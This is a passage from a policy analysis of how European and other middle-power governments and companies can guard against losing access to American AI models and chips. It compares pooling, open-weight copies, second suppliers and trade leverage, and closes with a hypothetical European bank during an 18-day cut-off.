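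| One year | About 17% | About 2.7 hours |
| Two years | About 3% | About 16 minutes |

A follower one year behind thus saves five-sixths of the compute, but its model handles tasks only a tenth as long, because the length of task that models can handle doubles 3.3 times a year. If the follower stays a year behind, its model improves as quickly as the leader's and the ratio remains one to ten, but the gap in hours keeps growing. When the follower's model can handle 27-hour tasks, the leader's can handle 270-hour tasks.

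The same arithmetic applies to Chinese models. If Moonshot released a major model once a year instead of every six months, its newest one would be six months old on average instead of three. In those extra three months, the leaders' horizons would grow by about 80 per cent.

These figures mostly describe software tasks, and a hospital that needs summaries of patient records may not need a model that can handle 27-hour programming projects. Switzerland's Apertus, a model trained from scratch, performs well below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. For work like this, users only need a model that is good enough, and such models get cheaper every year.

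A lag is far more damaging where people compete. A bank's security team with last year's model may face attackers who have this year's, and a software company whose AI can work alone for three hours will struggle against one whose AI can work for three days. A country can probably tolerate being a year behind more easily in its hospitals than in its cyber defences.

Some writers accept that the frontier is very expensive and conclude that a country should pay anyway. Leicht sets out the reasoning in *The Moonshot*. If frontier systems become decisive and the United States stays unreliable, a country without its own system is at the mercy of those that have one, so it should build one at almost any price. Leicht counts himself among the critics of that conclusion. For instance, the frontier may matter less than people fear, in which case a fast follower would do well enough. But he thinks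 the evidence is moving towards the worst case. The METR figures support him on how fast the frontier is advancing, though they do not measure how many uses need a frontier model.

### Single states and the EU as a bloc

The Economist's article is about "most" countries, so a few may be able to do better. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) draws on the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates. She agrees that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but denies that they must therefore depend on the United States or China. The Emirates have more money to spend on sovereign AI than almost any other country, yet their largest projects still run on American chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) favors cooperation among groups of countries, because no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. The EU is the obvious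 group to consider.

The argument about cost looks much weaker for the EU as a whole than for its individual members. The $100 billion that the editorial treats as the price of entry is roughly €90 billion, which is about 30 per cent of Portugal's annual output and 2 per cent of Germany's, but only half a per cent of the EU's. The EU could therefore pay, particularly if it spread the cost over several years. On paper, the Commission's target of €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories is already about that size.

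Europe has spread its effort thinly. The number of state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 to 44 between 2018 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but Europe still has only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing capacity. One of the EU's AI Factories, 1HealthAI in Galicia, has a budget of $97.1 million and covers human, animal and environmental health. Such centres are useful to local researchers and companies, and every government can show that it has one in its own country. A frontier effort would need most of the money and chips in one or two places, so 25 or more governments would have to pay for a laboratory in another country.

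The editorial's case against state-backed research is weaker than its case about money, since it relies on a single example. Quaero failed, but Airbus, which European governments also backed, caught up with Boeing after about three decades. A late entrant could still sell planes because airliners stay in service for 20 years or more, but a frontier model is out of date within months. The EU could avoid some of the weaknesses of a state laboratory by giving large, long-term contracts to a private company such as Mistral, but it would still have to choose the company and keep supporting it.

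Even by pooling their money, EU countries could not build both a rival to Nvidia and a leading chip factory within a few years at any plausible price. The United States does not fully control its chip supply either, since it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, and CNAS concludes that no country can. But the United States can retaliate much more easily than Portugal can against anyone who cuts off its supply.

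For a single European state, The Economist is right about frontier models and chips, but not about ordinary models that a ministry can run itself. For the EU, it is right about chips well into the 2030s. A European frontier model is affordable, but only if governments quickly agree to concentrate their money. The EU's next long-term budget starts in 2028. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models would be handling tasks about 12 times as long as today's before any money from that budget arrived.

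## What countries can do short of full independence

"Middle powers" are countries with advanced economies or large markets that cannot match the United States or China on their own. Most writers on them agree with The Economist that full independence is out of reach. Joshi and Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country keeps buying foreign technology but limits the harm any one supplier can do.

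Governments and companies can guard against losing access to foreign AI in four main ways. They can pool resources with other countries, keep open-weight models on their own machines, prepare to switch suppliers, or use their exports as leverage to protect their access to imports. No single method covers every kind of cut-off, because a foreign government might block access to one company's model, all of its country's models, a cloud service or chip supplies.

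### Pooling money, machines and companies

Canada had already planned to pool resources with allies when Washington issued its June order. Under the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published on 4 June, the country will build its most important AI infrastructure at home where it can, and otherwise work with allies or buy what is on the market. The strategy includes a warning about platforms that a foreign government can withdraw, and Washington's order eight days later showed that the risk was real.

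Canada's home-built AI computing capacity would meet only a small part of demand. Canadian businesses may need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030. Partnerships that the government was still finalising in June would provide 0.85 gigawatts by that year, or about 15 per cent, and could later grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The government expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest. It also plans a public supercomputer by 2031.

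Canada's main partner abroad is Germany. They launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in Munich on 14 February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Its members are supposed to use common AI models, share infrastructure and research, and open public contracts to each other's companies. CIGI's *Canada’s AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* criticises the strategy for glossing over the risks of great-power competition, but considers the alliance the strategy's most promising geopolitical idea. The alliance is still mostly at the planning stage. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced no new funding terms or deadlines when he visited Berlin in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026).

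Companies have moved faster. Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced a merger in April and signed it on 16 September. The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest account of the terms. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud company, StackIT. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies signed it.

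Cohere is much larger than Aleph Alpha. It has annual recurring revenue of $240 million, while Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and has since moved from frontier models to software that helps customers use AI. The merger therefore mainly gives Cohere a base in Germany. It matters less to buyers worried about a cut-off than the ability to run Cohere's models on their own machines, which they already had before the merger.

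EuroHPC, through which the EU and other participating states buy and run supercomputers, is the best existing example of pooled computing. Its systems include LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. Canada became its 39th participating state on 30 October, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Slashdot's *Canada to Join EU Network of Supercomputers* (2026) reports that Canadian companies, start-ups and researchers will be able to use European machines for AI development. The EU also reached agreements with South Korea and Brazil in June, but no shared computer or model from either appears to be public.

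The EU's gigafactories are meant to add far more capacity. On 30 July the Commission opened a tender for up to seven of them, with as much as €10 billion from the EU and national governments and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors. Brookings expects the first to start operating around mid-2028.

Pooled machines would give members somewhere to run AI if an American cloud provider refused to serve them, but they wouldn't protect against a ban on chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings wants other middle powers to join, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Even a partnership meant to bring in a new supplier can leave the buyer dependent on the same country. In February the Emirati company G42 agreed to set up a large supercomputer in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras. Joshi writes that India would host the machine under its own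 data rules and the Emirates would pay for it. All 38,000 chips in India's existing public AI programme also came from American companies.

Pooling is also the most expensive of the four strategies. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that European governments could plausibly raise only tens of billions with their present tools. It proposes joint EU borrowing to close the gap, but member states would have to agree unanimously on the budget behind it, and repayments on the EU's pandemic recovery debt begin in 2028.

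Agreements like these can also fail. A country that has built enough computing capacity for itself has less reason to share it, but may still benefit from the group's bargaining power. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a Portulans Institute paper by Alicia García-Herrero and Soumitra Dutta, raises this problem and acknowledges that it doesn't offer a solution.

### Keeping a copy of an open-weight model

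Open-weight models offer protection that does not depend on a treaty. A company can download a model and the software to run it, store both on machines that neither the developer nor a foreign cloud provider controls, and test the model on its own work. If the hosted model it normally uses becomes unavailable, the company can send its requests to the copy instead.

The chips are the main cost. At the October rental price for Nvidia's B300 chips, a server with eight of them costs about $540,000 a year. Such a server has enough memory for a model the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, but a large company would need several to give all its staff quick answers. Renting one server only for an 18-day emergency would cost about $27,000, but none may be available if many other buyers need them at the same time.

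A smaller model costs less and may be enough for summarising letters or sorting complaints. Companies could use smaller models to keep essential services running and let less urgent work wait.

A company's copy of an open-weight model falls further behind the leading models the longer a cut-off lasts. At the pace METR measured, the length of software task that leading models can handle grows tenfold in a year but by only about 12 per cent in 18 days. In a short cut-off, the gap that existed on the first day therefore matters more than the gap added since. The company can download newer open-weight models during a long cut-off, provided developers still release them.

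Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Brookings favors using Chinese or American ones where they can be adapted cheaply and securely, because building a European equivalent for symbolic reasons would waste money. It is more cautious about running a Chinese-controlled system inside a power grid or hospital, where regulators might object regardless of price. The distinction makes sense because a downloaded model that drafts reports on an isolated machine has far fewer ways to do harm than an industrial controller that receives updates from its maker.

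Canada's strategy includes an international effort to sustain open-source AI and a shared library of tools for researchers and small businesses. If the library also kept tested copies of models, with instructions for running them, it would help organisations too small to do this work themselves. The government has not said that the library will include these.

### Spreading purchases and preparing to switch

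Switching suppliers is cheaper for a company than running a model itself, if it has prepared. Its programs can send requests through software called a gateway, which passes them to whichever model the company chooses. The company needs a contract with a second supplier and a set of examples from its own work to check the second model's answers. Without those checks, a bank might restore its service within minutes but discover weeks later that the new model had misread loan documents.

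This preparation also helps with ordinary problems, such as price rises, technical failures and a supplier dropping a product. It can reduce quality, though, because a program that must work with several models cannot rely heavily on features that only one offers. The company also has to repeat its tests whenever either supplier changes its model.

Governments can make it easier to switch suppliers. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, wants them to require open standards and let customers take their data with them. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* adds that they should fund open-source software for connecting different models, and that like-minded countries should adopt the same standards so that large suppliers cannot ignore them. These measures would probably help more with clouds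 than with models. Moving a ministry's records out of one company's cloud mainly requires compatible formats and connections, which standards can provide, but two models that accept requests in the same format can still give different answers.

García-Herrero and Dutta propose that governments decide in advance which models may handle sensitive work and what should replace each one in an emergency. They also suggest measuring how many critical services have no alternative within a group of allied countries. This is a good measure because it would reveal hidden dependence, such as when a hospital's two suppliers both rent machines from the same American cloud.

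The main weakness of this strategy is that suppliers can fail for the same reason. Suppose a company thinks that each of two American developers has a 4 per cent chance of a cut-off in a given year. If the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.16 per cent. But if 1 percentage point of each risk comes from an order covering all American models, and the rest is independent, the chance of losing both is about 1.1 per cent, nearly seven times as high. A second American supplier still removes most of the risk of losing all access, but not the risk of an order from Washington that covers both suppliers.

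### Bargaining with things that others need

The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines if Washington cut off AI models. South Korea could do the same with the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japan with wafers and materials. American AI companies depend on all of these.

Threatening to withhold ASML's machines and maintenance might deter a long cut-off, but it would be a poor response to a sudden one. Chip factories would keep running on the machines they already have, although losing maintenance would affect them sooner than losing new machines. TSMC would probably suffer before any American company, and American users might notice nothing for months. ASML's most advanced machines also contain American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could stop ASML from building new ones.

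Brookings opposes using these assets as pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It thinks Washington might retaliate even against a group that made no threats. The US government could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the rules on who may use American clouds, or use its security relationships to discourage allies from joining. It could also use Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, against chips and chipmaking equipment. Several of these measures would hurt Europe faster than a shortage of ASML machines would hurt the United States.

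The EU can also set conditions on access to its market. García-Herrero and Dutta think that one middle power acting alone would achieve little this way, but that a large group could force AI companies to meet its standards. Europe's privacy law supports their view, since companies around the world adapted to it. But market conditions put pressure on companies, and the June order came from the US government. Anthropic already wanted its European customers back, so a fine or a ban would have punished it for obeying American law.

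European governments could still use market access as leverage before a crisis. European public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. AI accounts for only a small part of this, but a supplier that wanted the contracts might agree to leave a working copy of its model with a European operator. The operator could keep running that copy if access were later cut off, unless an American order had prevented the supplier from handing it over. OpenAI and Anthropic would be reluctant to agree, because a stolen copy could destroy much of their advantage. A supplier of open-weight models would give up far less by agreeing.

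The United Arab Emirates has tried offering benefits to the United States. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, including investments in American companies, and it hosts American supercomputers. Joshi describes these commitments as geopolitical insurance, and they have helped the Emirates get chips and advanced models. But they did not protect Emirati users of Fable 5 from the order of 12 June, which covered every foreign country. Few European governments could afford to spend as much, and the spending has also made the Emirates more dependent on Washington.

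### Where the proposals disagree

The main proposals differ partly because they address different risks. García-Herrero and Dutta compare shared computing capacity to a spare wheel. They want a small amount, just enough to keep critical services running until a country can negotiate or find another supplier. Brookings is also worried about industrial decline. It wants middle powers to build AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers may insist on a supplier subject to their own country's laws. Brookings doubts that middle powers can win on price, because China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

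If the only concern is being cut off, the spare wheel is much better value. The Brookings plan would take longer to help, since Noetra aims to have its first major model in about fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. But if the plan worked, Europe and its partners would have more products that others need, which would strengthen their bargaining position in the 2030s.

The two also disagree about where to begin. García-Herrero and Dutta want countries to sign an agreement on data, audits, shared benefits and disputes before they build anything together. Otherwise, a country might replace its dependence on Washington with dependence on whichever partner owned the computers. Brookings would start with a few governments and companies, one funded project and binding orders from customers. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*,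 likewise favours small groups whose members have complementary strengths.

Both sides cite Airbus. García-Herrero and Dutta stress that its members agreed on governance before investing, while Brookings stresses that the project had a company responsible for delivery and airlines ready to buy. The more recent example of Gaia-X favors Brookings, because this European cloud initiative spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American clouds. EuroHPC could be a model for a compromise, since its members both negotiated rules on access and bought computers. A short agreement on who may use shared machines in an emergency would be enough to start with, and the countries could settle intellectual property later.

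Joshi and Belli, both writing for Carnegie, are less concerned with building a bloc. Joshi accepts deals that rely on American chips if they give a country more control over its own data and services. Belli is warier of the word "sovereign" and would ask whether a project gives a country more freedom to choose, reduces its dependence on one supplier, and stays open without creating new weaknesses. The Indian supercomputer would do fairly well on the first question but only partly pass the second. Belli also admits that countries with different interests and unequal abilities find it hard to keep cooperating. Brookings proposes to solve this by giving members access in proportion to what they contribute, which might keep Germany in but could leave Portugal with very little.

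### A European bank during the 18 days

The June cut-off can be used to test all four strategies. Suppose a European bank had moved an assistant for its programmers and loan officers to Fable 5 on 10 June, the day after the model's release. The order came late on a Friday, European time, so the bank would have had the weekend to react. It would then have gone 12 working days without the model.

Even with no preparation, it could have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8, though it would have lost some quality and its engineers would have spent a weekend on the switch. The strategies would have mattered more to a bank that had deleted its old settings or designed new services around Fable 5.

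**Pooling** would have changed almost nothing, because the Sovereign Technology Alliance had no model to offer and the gigafactories did not exist. The EU's AI Factories serve start-ups, smaller companies and researchers, not a bank's daily operations.

**An open-weight copy** could have taken over that weekend if the bank had already tested it. Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3 were not yet out, but the bank could have used Kimi K2.7, a Cohere model or an older Mistral model. Programmers would probably have noticed the drop in quality more than loan officers. The copy would have been a poor substitute for Opus 4.8, but the bank could still have used it if Washington had extended the order to older models.

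**A second supplier** would have helped most. With a tested gateway, the bank could have switched within minutes to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not affect. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions, so a well-run bank should have had some of this in place.

**Leverage** would have been too slow. The allies appealed for access at Évian, but with no published result before Fable 5 returned.

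The ranking changes if the cut-off is broader or longer. The table gives a judgement of how each strategy would perform in two harsher cases.

| Strategy | All American models withdrawn for 18 days | No new American chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Useful only if shared machines are open to banks and ready to run a suitable model | Lets members share existing chips, or a stockpile if they have one |
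| Open-weight copy | The best protection, though at lower quality | Keeps working, but the bank cannot expand much |
| Second supplier | Works only if the supplier and its cloud are outside American control | Little help, because the main alternative chipmakers are also American |
| Leverage | Probably too slow | More useful, since a year is long enough for both sides to suffer |

If all American models were withdrawn, thousands of organisations would try to rent chips on the same day to run the same few open-weight models, and no bank could solve that problem alone. If 1,000 organisations each needed ten eight-chip servers, they would need 80,000 chips, or most of the chips in one planned gigafactory. Governments could write a clause into the gigafactory contracts that lets them redirect capacity to hospitals, banks and power companies in an emergency. Research projects and commercial customers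 would then have to wait, and would probably want a lower price in return.
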